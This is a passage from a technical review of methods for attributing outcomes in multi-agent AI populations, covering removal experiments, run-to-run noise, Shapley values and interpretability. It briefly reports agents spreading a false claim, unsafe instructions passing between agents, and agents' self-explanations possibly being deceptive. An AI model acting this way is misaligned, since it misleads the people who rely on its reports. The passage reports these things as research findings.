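| Messages | Evaluations | Correct group found | Violation rate before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 351 | 69% | 47% | 3% |
| 200 | 663 | 43% | 47% | 21% |
| 500 | 1,508 | 1 of 3 cases | 33% | 18% |

Chidichimo also had GPT-6 Astra, a language model, read each conversation and choose the messages to delete. Deleting them left violation rates of 1% to 3% at all three lengths. This suggests that it makes sense to have a language model propose the group and then test the proposal with a rerun, much as in AXIS. However, Chidichimo had planted the decisive messages in these conversations, which may have made them easy to spot. In conversations that the agents wrote themselves, Astra had to delete twice as many messages for the same reduction.

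The marketplace is a harder case than any of these. One adopter alone can't trigger the switch, so every agent would score zero on both measures, and the smallest effective group is far larger than a shortlist of eight. A program could still find 41 agents to remove by starting with no agents and adding them back until one more would trigger the switch, but a different order would give a different 41. Shapley values, the subject of the next section, address this by averaging an agent's effect over many possible groups.

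### How many runs it takes to see one agent's effect

Even when one agent does affect the outcome, random variation between runs can hide the effect. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents repeatedly on the same 500 tasks. With an identical setup, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6 percentage points. The variation persisted at temperature 0, a setting that should make a language model choose the same words every time. In many ordinary simulators, a researcher can cancel much of this noise by reusing the same random numbers with and without an agent, but this is often impossible with language models.

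Random variation between runs can look like the effect of removing an agent. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a team of agents that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. The researchers removed, one at a time, agents that act only after the ranking is finished and so cannot affect it. The ranking's accuracy still changed by up to 2.4 points, because each test ran the whole system again. Someone who attributed the largest change to the removal would have concluded that the agent that writes up the results was making the ranking worse.

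The number of runs needed to avoid such mistakes follows from a standard calculation. Suppose a researcher makes n runs with the agent and n without it, and results vary between identical runs with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To detect a real effect δ 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none, δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

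n ≈ 16σ²/δ².

Bjarnason and colleagues' figures fit this formula. With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point change takes about 9 runs per condition, and detecting a 1-point change takes 36.

Suppose the outcome is the share of N agents that adopt a norm, and each agent affects only its own choice. Making one agent choose differently changes the share by 1/N, so n ≈ 16σ²N². If σ stays the same as the population grows, the number of runs rises with the square of N. If the agents vary independently, σ shrinks as 1/√N, and the number of runs rises in proportion to N. The table assumes that σ is 10 percentage points for five agents.

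| | 5 agents | 1,000 agents, σ shrinks | 1,000 agents, σ fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run spread, σ | 10 points | 0.7 points | 10 points |
| Effect of one agent, δ | 20 points | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Runs per condition | 4 | 800 | 160,000 |
| Runs to test every agent once | 24 | about 800,000 | about 160 million |

In the last row, all the tests share one set of baseline runs. The earlier estimate of $65 billion was for repeating OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run only once for each agent, with that agent removed.

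How the agents influence one another determines which column is more realistic. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that settle on a shared word in *Indirect tipping*. They report that the share of dissenters needed to overturn the word can vary substantially between runs in small populations, but varies less in larger ones. This finding favors the column in which σ shrinks.

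In a supply chain, adding more agents won't necessarily average out random differences between runs, because each company's orders become the next company's demand, so small early differences grow along the chain. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) had four agents run a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier, and measured the ratio of each company's order fluctuations to those of customer demand. In two runs with the same model, settings and sequence of customer demand, the supplier's ratio was 8 in one and 134 in the other. In one round of games, a fire at the supplier's plant appeared to multiply the factory's fluctuations by about six, while in another it appeared to make almost no difference.

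### Changing a group, a rule or a set of links

Changing many agents at once avoids most of these problems. If a tenth of the population acts differently, the share of adopters shifts by 10 points whatever the size of the population. With σ fixed at 10 points, the formula gives 16 runs per condition for both 1,000 agents and a million. Removing a large enough group also overcomes redundancy, because it can take the number of adopters below the threshold. But someone has to decide which agents to group, and there are far more possible groups than anyone could test.

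Position in the network is a promising way to choose which agents to remove or change. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that had already agreed on one of two words. They made some of the agents use the other word every time and looked for the smallest group that would convert the population in at least half of 200 runs. On the network with the most uneven connections, the median size of this group was 3% of agents when it consisted of the best-connected ones, 16% when it was chosen at random, and 35% when it consisted of the least connected. For a few words, between 1 and 32 of the 10,000 agents were enough, so a single agent's influence can be much greater than its share of the population.

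In 15 of the conditions the researchers tested, the agreement collapsed even though no agent was instructed to use the other word. Without that comparison, they would have attributed the change to the group when it was going to happen anyway.

The result also depends on what the group promotes. In one of Flint and colleagues' populations, a committed 3% of agents could move everyone from one word to another, while the reverse change required more than 63%. They also found that a group can sometimes reach a difficult target by first converting the population to a third word, although fewer than 10% of these detours reduced the total number of agents required. An investigator who tests only direct changes could therefore wrongly conclude that a small group was harmless.

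Passaro and colleagues could do so many runs because they didn't query a language model at each step. Instead, all agents in a population draw words from the same table of probabilities, which was extracted from the model beforehand. Experiments with live models are much smaller. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) reports one with ten agents, in which the researchers gave one, three or five of them a false history of past rounds. For the smaller of the two models, the number of agents that abandoned the group's word peaked at an average of 1.0, 2.5 and 3.2, respectively. These averages never exceed the number of agents given a false history, so they don't show that the change spread to other agents.

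Another option is to change a rule that all the agents follow. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) add one sentence to every agent's instructions and compare the result with an otherwise identical run. In a simulated neighborhood of 32 homes, the share of white households leaving per half-year was 2.4 percentage points higher than the share of Black households. A sentence expressing reluctance to live mostly among other groups widened this gap to 6.0 points, and one expressing a wish for children to grow up among different kinds of people narrowed it to 0.7. Testing eight rules took 108 runs, and the number of comparisons depends on the number of rules, not the number of households.

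Across four simulated worlds, 12 of 23 rules had a clear effect in the predicted direction. But wording matters, since some phrasings of a rule about disliking inequality raised the outcome and others lowered it. The agents may also do something other than what the rule describes, which an investigator who looked only at the outcome would miss. When Liu and colleagues added a sentence about the benefits of getting to know new neighbors, households directed 34% of their actions toward neighbors, compared with 43% without it.

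Some outcomes depend on which agents are connected to each other, and removing a single agent would not reveal this. In one test by Passaro and colleagues, agents never agreed on a word when they could all meet one another, but always did when each had only a few fixed neighbors and the network had no large hubs. The researchers then kept each agent's number of links but drew new neighbors before every interaction, and agreement disappeared in all 300 runs at every population size. This is good evidence that the agents agreed because they kept meeting the same neighbors.

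### When there is nothing to run again

All of these experiments require a version of the population that researchers can rerun. AXIS needs a simulator that can restart from a chosen moment, force one agent to act differently, and compute how all the others respond. Driving researchers have such simulators, and OpenAI could in principle rerun its own agents. A simulator of Meta's personal agents would have to include each agent's private files and memory, and the people, shops and websites it deals with.

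A researcher with an agent's transcript and access to its underlying model can at least replay one decision. Chidichimo did this with logs from another team's experiment, in which some agents had spread a false claim that a colleague was traveling. When selected messages were deleted, the original models gave the false answer 2% of the time instead of 58%. Such a replay shows what one agent would have done, but not how the others would have responded.

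Replays also use many more tokens when an agent has read a great deal. Analyzing one decision based on 500 messages took 4.6 million tokens, and Chidichimo notes that the total can grow with the square of the number of messages. At that rate, analyzing a decision based on 70,000 messages would take about 90 billion tokens. Some 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged roughly 70,000 messages and files during a security incident in July 2026, although perhaps no single agent read them all.

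A researcher can also build a simulator and check it against public data. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated online forum 30 times, for 30 days each, and compared its activity, social networks, toxicity and repeated interactions with those of 30 matching periods on Voat, a real platform. A close match on these measures is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the simulator would respond correctly if an agent were removed. Liu and colleagues point out that different rules can produce the same overall pattern.

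The least demanding substitute for running the experiment is to have a language model predict its result. The judge in *Agents that Matter* (2026) reads the agents' transcripts, disregards the ones on a list, and predicts whether the rest would have completed the task. This requires only records, but the answer is an untested prediction, as are the causal claims in any narration written without a simulator.

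The company that runs a population can also change the instructions of a random half of its agents and compare the two halves. But agents in one half can affect those in the other. If the new instructions make agents buy concert tickets sooner, agents with the old instructions will find fewer left. The two halves would then differ greatly in how many tickets they bought, even if the total number sold stayed the same.

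## Dividing an outcome among the agents that produced it

When 100 agents adopt a payment format and the marketplace needs only 60 adopters to switch, it would still switch without any one of them. Researchers can still divide credit for the switch among the agents, which they call attribution. Their standard tool is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a fair way to split a group's winnings among its members. It gives each of the 100 adopters 1% of the credit. Calculating it exactly is infeasible for more than a few dozen agents. A related formula can divide some outcomes among a million agents in milliseconds, but it doesn't measure what would have happened without a given agent.

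### Every order of arrival

An agent's Shapley value is the average change in the outcome when that agent joins, taken over all possible orders in which the agents could join one at a time. In the marketplace, the 60th adopter to join triggers the switch, and each of the 100 agents is 60th in 1% of the orders.

Suppose that rescuing the victim earns the search-and-rescue robots 6 points and requires the flying robot (F) and either of the two ground robots (G1 and G2). The table shows how many points each robot adds in each order.

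| Order of joining | F | G1 | G2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, G1, G2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| F, G2, G1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| G1, F, G2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| G1, G2, F | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| G2, F, G1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| G2, G1, F | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that removing the obstacle earns another 3 points and requires both ground robots. Whichever of them joins second adds the 3 points, so each adds 1.5 on average. The final values are 4 for F and 2.5 for each ground robot, which add up to the team's 9 points. If we instead removed one robot at a time, the team would lose 6 points without F and 3 without each ground robot, and these losses add up to 12 points rather than 9.

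In general, the Shapley value of agent i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

N is the number of agents, and the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include agent i. |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the outcome when only its members take part. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before agent i. For G1 in the rescue, the only group that adds to the sum is {F}. F alone joins before G1 in one order out of six, so G1's value is 6/6 = 1.

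The Shapley value is the only way of dividing an outcome that has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole outcome.
- Symmetry: two agents that make the same difference to every group get the same share, as G1 and G2 do.
- Null player: an agent that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- Linearity: the shares of two outcomes added together are the sums of the separate shares. This is why we could treat the rescue and the obstacle separately.

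The formula is hard to compute for large populations because it needs v(S) for every possible group, and N agents form 2^N groups, counting the empty one. Three robots form 8 groups, 20 agents form about a million, and 100 agents form about 10³⁰. Each group also needs several runs because the results vary. *Agents that Matter* calculates exact Shapley values for language-model teams of up to six agents, including an orchestrator that assigns the work. Six agents form 63 non-empty groups. With 100 tasks and three runs per task, one six-agent team needs 18,900 runs, and a 20-agent team would need about 315 million.

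The usual shortcut is to sample the orders or groups at random. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, tried this on small learning teams. For three equally fast predators chasing a prey, estimates from 1,000 samples differed from the exact values by 5% on average. They then applied it to six agents that harvest apples and found that one had a value close to zero. That agent wandered around the map without picking anything, and removing it left the team's reward about the same, at roughly 450. Even in this simple game, taking 1,000 samples with five agents took about ten hours on a desktop computer.

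### What an absent agent does instead

Some games can be played with a player missing, but a simulator often needs every agent to do something. Heuillet and colleagues tried making the absent agents stand still, move at random or copy a teammate's actions. In the apple game, the values for standing still differed from those for copying by 73 reward units on average, close to one agent's entire share. The choice of replacement matters partly because the replacement's actions can also harm the team. For example, agents moving at random can strip a tree of its last apples. In *MACIE* (2025), absent agents follow a baseline policy, so the values depend on how good that policy is.

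*Agents that Matter* shows how much this choice affects the credit assigned to language-model agents. In teams with an orchestrator, removing agents concentrates the credit on a few of them, because the whole team can stop working without its orchestrator. Giving agents a different language model while keeping their roles spreads the credit much more evenly. An agent's share also depends on which outcome is measured. In a medical team, replacing the model behind the specialist slightly reduced diagnostic accuracy but produced the largest gain in ethical reasoning.

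Removing one agent at a time may be good enough for a team that has one indispensable member. Across the experiments, this method ranked agents in roughly the same order as Shapley values, with average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82, and used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than methods that test many groups. The agreement was much weaker, between 0.10 and 0.50, in a team where two agents had the same role. Having a language model predict how each group would do could save even more tokens, but in a planning game the predictions disagreed with the actual runs in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success when the team failed. GPT-5.4's predictions were no better than those of the smaller GPT-5-mini.

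### When, who and what in a simulated crash

A market crash or a burst of inflation unfolds over many steps, so an agent's total share is only part of the explanation. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats each action as a player. Ten agents acting for about 34 steps take about 340 actions. An action's value is its contribution to a measure of risk when that risk first exceeds a threshold set by experts.

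To find what a group of actions would have done alone, a program replays the run with those actions kept and every other action replaced by a predefined safe one. Tang and colleagues use 1,000 random orders, which requires about 340,000 replays to explain one event. They tested whether 1,000 orders were enough on runs with 20 actions, where the exact values could still be computed, and the estimates usually matched those values almost perfectly.

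It is feasible to run this many replays because the language models aren't run again. Every action is either the recorded one or the safe one, and only the simulated economy, market or network responds. The replays therefore miss how other agents would have reacted to a changed action. If one trader's panic made nine others sell, a replay without the panic still includes the nine sales. In AXIS, by contrast, the other cars could react.

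Once every action has a value, researchers can add up the values by step, agent or type of behavior. The table gives the range of average results across five language models.

| | Economy | Market | Social network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Average steps | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Risk | Unstable inflation | Unstable prices | Spread of opinions |
| Safe action | Work and consume at a rate of 80% | Hold | Do nothing |
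| Delay between risk and event | 46–79% of the run | 3–22% | 0–2% |
| Concentration among agents | 0.46–0.61 | 0.43–0.51 | 0.33–0.40 |
| Concentration among behaviors | 0.51–0.74 | 0.57–0.75 | 0.62–0.65 |

The row on delay shows when the event began by comparing the step at which it happened with the first step by which the accumulated contributions had passed 90% of the threshold. In the economy, the actions that led to the event were typically complete long before anything looked wrong. With a delay of 70%, the contributions to an event at step 34 had passed that level by about step 10. In the market and the social network, the decisive actions came shortly before the event. The economy and the market use the same formula for risk, so the formula alone can't explain the difference.

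Tang and colleagues also conclude that a small subset of agents usually drives an extreme event, but their figures support this only weakly. They measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents contribute equally and approaches 1 when one agent accounts for everything. If five of ten agents contributed equally and the rest contributed nothing, the coefficient would be 0.5, about what they found in the economy and the market. The values for the social network would fit 13 of 20 agents contributing equally and the rest nothing. Individual cases can still be informative. In one market run, an agent with a high contribution had instructions to trade for the short term, while one with a low contribution was told to invest for the long term.

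Another of the paper's conclusions, that agents tend to raise or lower risk together, is doubtful for the market. The measure is 1 when all contributions at a step have the same sign. It averaged 0.25 to 0.35 in the market, but ten contributions of equal size with random signs would average 0.25, and unequal sizes would raise that figure. The claim is more convincing for the economy and the social network, where the values were between 0.37 and 0.73.

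To test whether the values were faithful, the researchers replaced the ten highest-valued actions with safe ones. With GPT-4o mini, this reduced risk by 45% in the economy and 60% in the market, compared with 8% and 1% for ten random actions. Across all scenarios and models, Shapley values did better than single removals in 14 of 15 comparisons, and in 10 of 15 when the researchers replaced only three actions. Letting a language model score the actions from the records usually worked little better than choosing at random. These results favor the Shapley values, but the test uses the same kind of replay as the calculation, so it can't reveal errors caused by agents not reacting.

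Tang and colleagues leave much larger systems to future work. For OpenAI's 10,000 mathematical agents, sampling 1,000 random orders would require 10 million runs of the team, even if each player were a whole agent instead of a single action. If a full run costs $6.5 million, as estimated earlier, and a run with a partial team costs half that on average, the total would exceed $30 trillion.

### Fading in a million agents together

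In a very large population, the agents that join before any particular agent in a random order are a good sample of everyone, so the group halfway through the order resembles the full population at half strength. In 1974, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley used this idea to replace the average over orders with an integral, which avoids the need for random orders. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) applies their method to populations of agents.

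The method starts from numbers that describe each agent, such as how often it posts, and a macro indicator f, which is one number calculated from all of them. Every agent begins at a baseline b, usually zero. All agents then move together toward their observed values, and τ is the fraction of the way they have gone. With one number xᵢ per agent, the Aumann–Shapley value is

φᵢ = (xᵢ − b) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dτ.

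The derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the indicator changes, at each point on the path, when only agent i's number changes. The integral averages this rate over the path, and multiplying the average by the total change in agent i's number gives that agent's contribution. If several numbers describe an agent, the program does this for each number and adds the results. The contributions of all agents add up to the total change in the indicator, so the method satisfies efficiency, and it also has the other three properties.

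This is fast because automatic differentiation, the technique used to train neural networks, finds the derivatives for all agents in one backward pass, which takes about as much work as calculating the indicator once. By default, the program does this at 30 points along the way. If calculating the indicator takes twice as long for twice as many agents, so does the attribution. For some indicators, one can solve the integral by hand and use the resulting formula instead. The table compares such a formula with Shapley values from 1,000 samples on the same computer.

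| Agents | Aumann–Shapley | Sampled Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 milliseconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.6 milliseconds | 91 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 9 milliseconds | 15.5 minutes |

At a million agents, the new method is about 100,000 times faster, but ordinary sampling still took only a quarter of an hour. Both methods applied a formula to recorded numbers instead of rerunning the agents, which saves far more time than replacing random orders with an integral. When an indicator is this easy to recalculate, the time needed for single removals also grows in proportion to the number of agents.

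The researchers put the largest earlier uses of Shapley values at about 1,000 agents and their own at 1,670 times as many. The gap is larger than that, since Tang and colleagues used at most 20 agents. However, the million "agents" in the new study are accounts on a social network for people. The researchers also tested the method on language-model simulations with 10, 20 and 1,000 agents. In the largest, language models supplied only some of the personalities and messages, and the rest of the process was fixed. In the two smaller simulations, the method ranked agents similarly to sampled Shapley values.

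The indicator can be more complex than a simple formula. The researchers also trained a neural network to imitate one of their indicators and divided its output among all 1.67 million accounts in 17 seconds. With the default 30 points, the sum of the contributions was off by 39%. Using 120 points and placing more of them near the start reduced the error to 0.3%. Anyone can check for this error because the contributions have to add up to a known total.

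### Who gets the credit on Bluesky

The main study covers 1,671,587 people who were active on the social network Bluesky between April 7 and April 20, 2026. For each of five topics, the researchers described every account by its number of followers, posts on the topic and replies to those posts, all on a logarithmic scale. Their "heat" indicator is log(1 + A × B × C), where A, B and C are the averages of these three numbers over all accounts.

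To test whether a small sample would give the same answer as the full data, the study drew random panels of 100 accounts, some from all accounts and some from the most visible 5%, judged by followers and activity on the topic. It included the second kind because researchers who simulate a social network with 100 agents may well choose prominent accounts. The table shows how the heat of a technology topic divides among accounts ranked by followers.

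| Accounts included | Top 1% | Next 9% | Other 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 visible | 11.3% | 36.7% | 52.0% |
| 100 random | 0.8% | 9.7% | 89.5% |
| 10,000 random | 4.2% | 14.9% | 80.8% |
| 100,000 random | 3.9% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| All 1,671,587 | 3.7% | 19.9% | 76.4% |

In the full data, ordinary accounts get about three quarters of the credit. In the visible panels, the top tenth of accounts gets 48%, twice its share in the full data. The shift toward top accounts is much larger for other indicators. For the variance, which measures how much accounts differ from one another, the top 1% gets 78% of the total in the visible panels and 10% in the full data. The top group's share is too high in the visible panels for all five topics and all four indicators. For heat, though, the difference for a single topic is often no larger than the variation between panels.

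The visible panels gave the top 1% too much credit mostly because they included so many of its accounts. About 20 of the 100 visible accounts belonged to the top 1%, compared with one in a typical random panel. The excess credit disappeared when the researchers defined the top 1% by replies received instead of followers.

A random panel of 100 accounts gives the top 1% too little credit, because it usually misses the few accounts with many followers and posts that receive a lot of it. This makes the panel an unreliable substitute for the full population. With 100,000 random accounts, or 6% of the total, every share is within half a percentage point of the full result. According to the abstract of *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems*, indicators like these require attribution at full scale, but the paper's figures suggest that a large random sample would be enough.

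It is less clear that the full data reveal who made a topic popular. Solving the integral for heat gives account i the share

⅓ × (aᵢ/Σa + bᵢ/Σb + cᵢ/Σc),

where a, b and c stand for the account's followers, posts and replies on the logarithmic scale. Exactly a third of the credit therefore depends on followers alone, and some of it goes to people who never mentioned the topic. The logarithm also favors ordinary accounts. An account with a million followers gets only three times as much of this third as one with 100 followers. With 90% of all accounts in the lowest group, that group was almost certain to receive most of this part of the credit, whatever happened on Bluesky during the two weeks of the study.

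The same problem appears in the variance. In the full data, the top 1% received between 9.6% and 9.8% of it for every topic, from tariffs to wrestling. Because this share barely changes across such different topics, it probably reflects how followers are distributed, which is the same for all of them.

Adding up the heat by day is more informative. Discussion of WrestleMania, a wrestling event, peaked on April 19, right after its first night. The lowest 90% of accounts had 82% of the credit that day. Discussion of the Masters golf tournament peaked on April 13, as talk about the final round spread. These peaks match the real events, although a simple count of posts might have shown them too.

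### When one factor can correct a sample

The paper's Attribution Scaling Bias theorem is about when a researcher can correct the shares from a small panel by multiplying them all by the same number. It covers samples of at least two agents from a larger population, and indicators that have continuous second derivatives and don't depend on the order in which the agents are listed.

In the theorem, an indicator is linear if it is an average of the form (1/n) Σ μ(xᵢ), where μ depends only on one agent's own numbers. The function μ can be curved, so the average of the squared opinions counts as linear. If the sample and the population use the same μ, and the indicator differs from its baseline value in both, then the same factor always converts each sampled agent's share in the population into its share in the sample. For nonlinear indicators, the theorem shows only that such a factor may not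 exist, using particular populations and samples for two families of indicators, one of which is the variance.

The variance illustrates this well because the integral has a simple solution. With a baseline of zero, agent i's contribution is xᵢ(xᵢ − mean)/N. The table shows the same two agents, with opinions 3 and 1, in a pair and in a population of four.

| Opinions | Mean | Variance | Agent with opinion 3 | Agent with opinion 1 |
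|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 3, 1, −1, −3 | 0 | 5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |

No single factor can turn 2.25 and 0.25 into 1.5 and −0.5, because one number changes sign and the other doesn't. Ordinary Shapley values give the same result, including the negative number, if absent agents have the opinion 0. When the agent with opinion 1 joins first, the opinions go from 0 and 0 to 0 and 1, and the variance rises by 0.25. When it joins second, they go from 3 and 0 to 3 and 1, which are closer together, so the variance falls by 1.25. The average of the two changes is −0.5.

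The sign of an agent's contribution also depends on the baseline. If both agents start from 2, the mean of the pair, each contributes 0.5. In the population of four, starting from the mean, which is 0, leaves that row unchanged. With these baselines, neither agent's contribution changes sign between the pair and the larger population. But the two contribute equally in the pair, while one contributes nine times as much as the other in the larger population, so multiplying the pair's contributions by a single factor still can't give the contributions in the larger population.

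The paper's abstract goes further than the theorem and states that a correcting factor exists exactly when the indicator is linear. The researchers also conjecture that every nonlinear indicator fails for some population. This conjecture is false. If a nonlinear indicator depends only on the sum of the agents' numbers, a small change has the same effect whichever agent makes it, so with a baseline of zero each agent's share is its number divided by the sum.

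The square of the average opinion, for example, is nonlinear in the theorem's sense. In a pair with opinions 3 and 1, the agents' shares are 75% and 25%. If two more agents join with opinions 5 and 7, the original pair's shares fall to 18.75% and 6.25%. One agent still has three times the share of the other, and multiplying both shares by four restores the original values. The same argument works for any smooth function of the sum, any baseline and any population in which the shares exist.

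This exception covers some useful indicators. For example, if the outcome depends only on how many agents adopted a payment format, a sample preserves the ratios between agents even if the effect of each new adopter varies widely. Heat doesn't qualify because it depends on three separate averages. After the best possible correction, the visible Bluesky panels still had a relative error of 10% to 13% for four topics and 30% for the fifth. The error for the variance was about 90%.

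A better sample can reduce error that a correction factor can't. The researchers prove that the error for the variance disappears when the sample has the same mean as the population. For instance, two agents with opinions 3 and −3 have equal shares of the variance, both as a pair and within the population of four. Random panels tend to have about the same mean as the population. Their error for the technology topic was 5% with 100 accounts and 0.2% with 100,000.

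A researcher may not need the other agents' data. The formula for the variance uses only the agent's own number and the population's mean and size, and the formula for heat uses three totals. Meta could publish such totals for its personal agents without releasing any transcripts, and an outside researcher could then calculate the exact share of any agent whose own numbers are available. The estimates from the small panels are wrong because they use the panel's totals instead of the population's.

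### A share of a number is not a cause

The researchers state that by an agent having driven a phenomenon, they mean that it has a large share of the indicator. They don't claim that the phenomenon would have been smaller without it. For example, suppose a celebrity on a social network writes one post and 10,000 people respond with posts of their own. The formula credits those posts to the people who wrote them, and credits the celebrity only for the original post, its replies and having followers. Celebrities could therefore have started every discussion on Bluesky even though ordinary accounts have a large share of the indicator.

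Tang and colleagues' Shapley values come somewhat closer to measuring causes, because the simulated market responds when an action changes. Getting that information about a million agents would require rerunning them or having a reliable model of how they influence one another. Applying a formula to the final records can't provide that information, however fast the formula runs.

Some results also depend on choices with no obviously right answer. Replacing the zero baseline with the population average hardly changed the ranking of accounts by heat. Using each account's first-day activity as the baseline produced a ranking almost unrelated to the original, with a correlation of 0.10. That baseline might be sensible for explaining why a topic grew during those two weeks.

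The indicator also has to change smoothly. If a marketplace switches at exactly 60 adopters, a researcher would have to replace the sudden switch with a steep curve. The shares would then explain the curve, and the researchers acknowledge that their conclusions about smoothed indicators may not carry over to the originals.

Even correct shares may be of little use to a person when there are many agents. The average Bluesky account has 0.00006% of the total. In the simulation with 1,000 agents, assigning a neutral action to the five agents with the largest shares reduced the indicator by only 1.5%, so a list of the top contributors would explain almost none of the outcome.

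Grouping the agents produces numbers people can read, but the numbers depend on which groups someone chooses. For the technology topic, the top 1% of accounts had 3.7% of the heat when ranked by followers and 14.0% when ranked by how often they posted. A moderator can't learn from these figures what the accounts wrote or why anyone replied.

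## Examining or questioning individual agents when no agent intends the outcome

Attribution divides an outcome among agents but doesn't explain why any of them acted as it did. To find out, a researcher can examine the neural network that controls an agent or, if the agent runs on a language model, read its messages and ask it questions. Both approaches study one agent at a time. Some researchers expect them to help explain whole populations, while others argue that important causes lie in how agents interact and can't be found in any one agent. The dispute matters most when no agent intends the outcome, because even a complete and honest account of an agent's reasons would then include no reason for the outcome.

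### Looking inside the networks

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that tools for studying a single trained network can also help explain groups of agents. One of these tools, activation patching, tests what one part of a network does. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies that part's activity from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Suppose a robot detects a victim in the first run but not in the second. If copying one part's activity into the second run makes the robot attempt a rescue, that part probably carries the information that a victim is nearby. The technique also works on language models. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) studies how they track whether a text refers to one thing or several.

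Single neurons are hard to interpret because each usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite the original network's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Circuit discovery looks for a small set of connected parts that carry out one computation, such as detecting a repeated pattern in text.

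Poupart and colleagues suggest comparing agents' internal activity to find which agents share a role. This could greatly reduce the number of explanations a large population needs, much as the shared policy did for the Spanish flights. They also suggest finding the words in a message that most influenced its recipient, and making a swarm more cooperative by adding a chosen pattern to its agents' internal activity. They call these ideas speculative and report no experiment with several agents.

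Little work has tested the idea since then. *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes tracing how information passes between agents to prevent groupthink without destroying useful coordination, but this is also a research agenda. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), existing work of this kind on language-model agents covers only toy environments or static settings. One result with several players, which applied sparse autoencoders to the board game Diplomacy, is discussed later with the language-model summaries.

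If 10,000 agents run on the same model, a researcher has to identify the model's features only once. But each agent has read different text, so the researcher has to record which features were active in each agent at each step. For OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, that would mean recording the activity behind about 130 billion tokens. Outsiders can't do this if the owner keeps the model's internals private.

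Even within one network, examining the parts separately can miss how they work together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) counts the ways several parts could affect an output, using formulas with terms up to the third degree. For two parts, x and y, there are ten possible terms including the constant, and three of them (xy, x²y and xy²) involve both parts. Patching one part at a time misses those three, or 30%. For five parts, it misses 71%, and the same count gives 99.8% for 100. These are possible interactions, and many may be weak or absent in a real network. In 171 of 185 tests on three language models, however, the predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible when the researchers patched two parts together.

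### Asking the agents

*Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) argues that groups of language-model agents are unusually easy to interpret for such complex systems. Older artificial-life simulations often consist of grid cells that each follow a rule simple enough to look up in a table. A language-model agent is far more complicated, but it writes its messages and memory files in ordinary language, and a researcher can ask it why it did or didn't act. The researcher can also edit a memory file and run the agents again to see whether the group behaves differently.

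Agents also leave traces in their surroundings, such as shared files and tool calls. Najarro and colleagues describe an experiment by Shapira and colleagues in which six agents with their own virtual computers communicated by chat and email, and unsafe instructions spread from one agent to another. They also describe an archive of several months and millions of interactions on Moltbook, a social platform populated mainly by AI agents, which shows that traces can be collected on a large scale. But neither example, as they describe it, tests whether agents can correctly explain what their group did.

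Najarro and colleagues acknowledge that agents' statements about themselves can be deceptive or incomplete, and recommend checking them against other evidence. The natural-language autoencoder is one promising check. It trains a model to describe its own internal activity in words and then reconstruct the activity from the description, so a description that leaves out too much will produce a poor reconstruction. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent's explanation also depends on the conversation leading up to it, so two investigators may get different accounts from the same agent. An investigator could put identical questions to 10,000 agents, but would then have to summarize all their answers.

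Even an honest agent can report only what it knows. A personal agent that bought a concert ticket can explain that its user asked for one, but not why the concert sold out in a minute unless it knows how many other agents were trying to buy tickets.

### What the critics deny

Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, compare the problem to an old debate in psychology about whether people's behavior depends mainly on their character or on their situation. Training gives an agent something like a character, and its situation consists of its prompt and the messages it receives. Ferrarotti and colleagues conclude that collective behavior "cannot be fully explained by analyzing individual agents or environmental factors in isolation".

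Their formal model makes the claim more precise. Agent i forms its next internal state hᵢ from what it observes, eᵢ, and what it receives from others, dᵢ. What each agent receives depends on the states of all of them:

hᵢ = fᵢ(eᵢ, dᵢ), where (d₁, …, dₙ) = φ(h₁, …, hₙ), using the states from the previous step.

Examining agent i can at best reveal fᵢ. The rule for exchanging information, φ, and the full set of starting states don't belong to any single agent. Ferrarotti and colleagues therefore reject the idea that explaining one model would explain every population of its copies, since identical agents can produce different outcomes if they start differently or have different connections. They still call for more research on how the agents' training affects groups. The formal model also allows an explanation based on all the agents together, because someone who knew φ, every fᵢ, the starting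 states and what the agents observed could calculate what the group would do.

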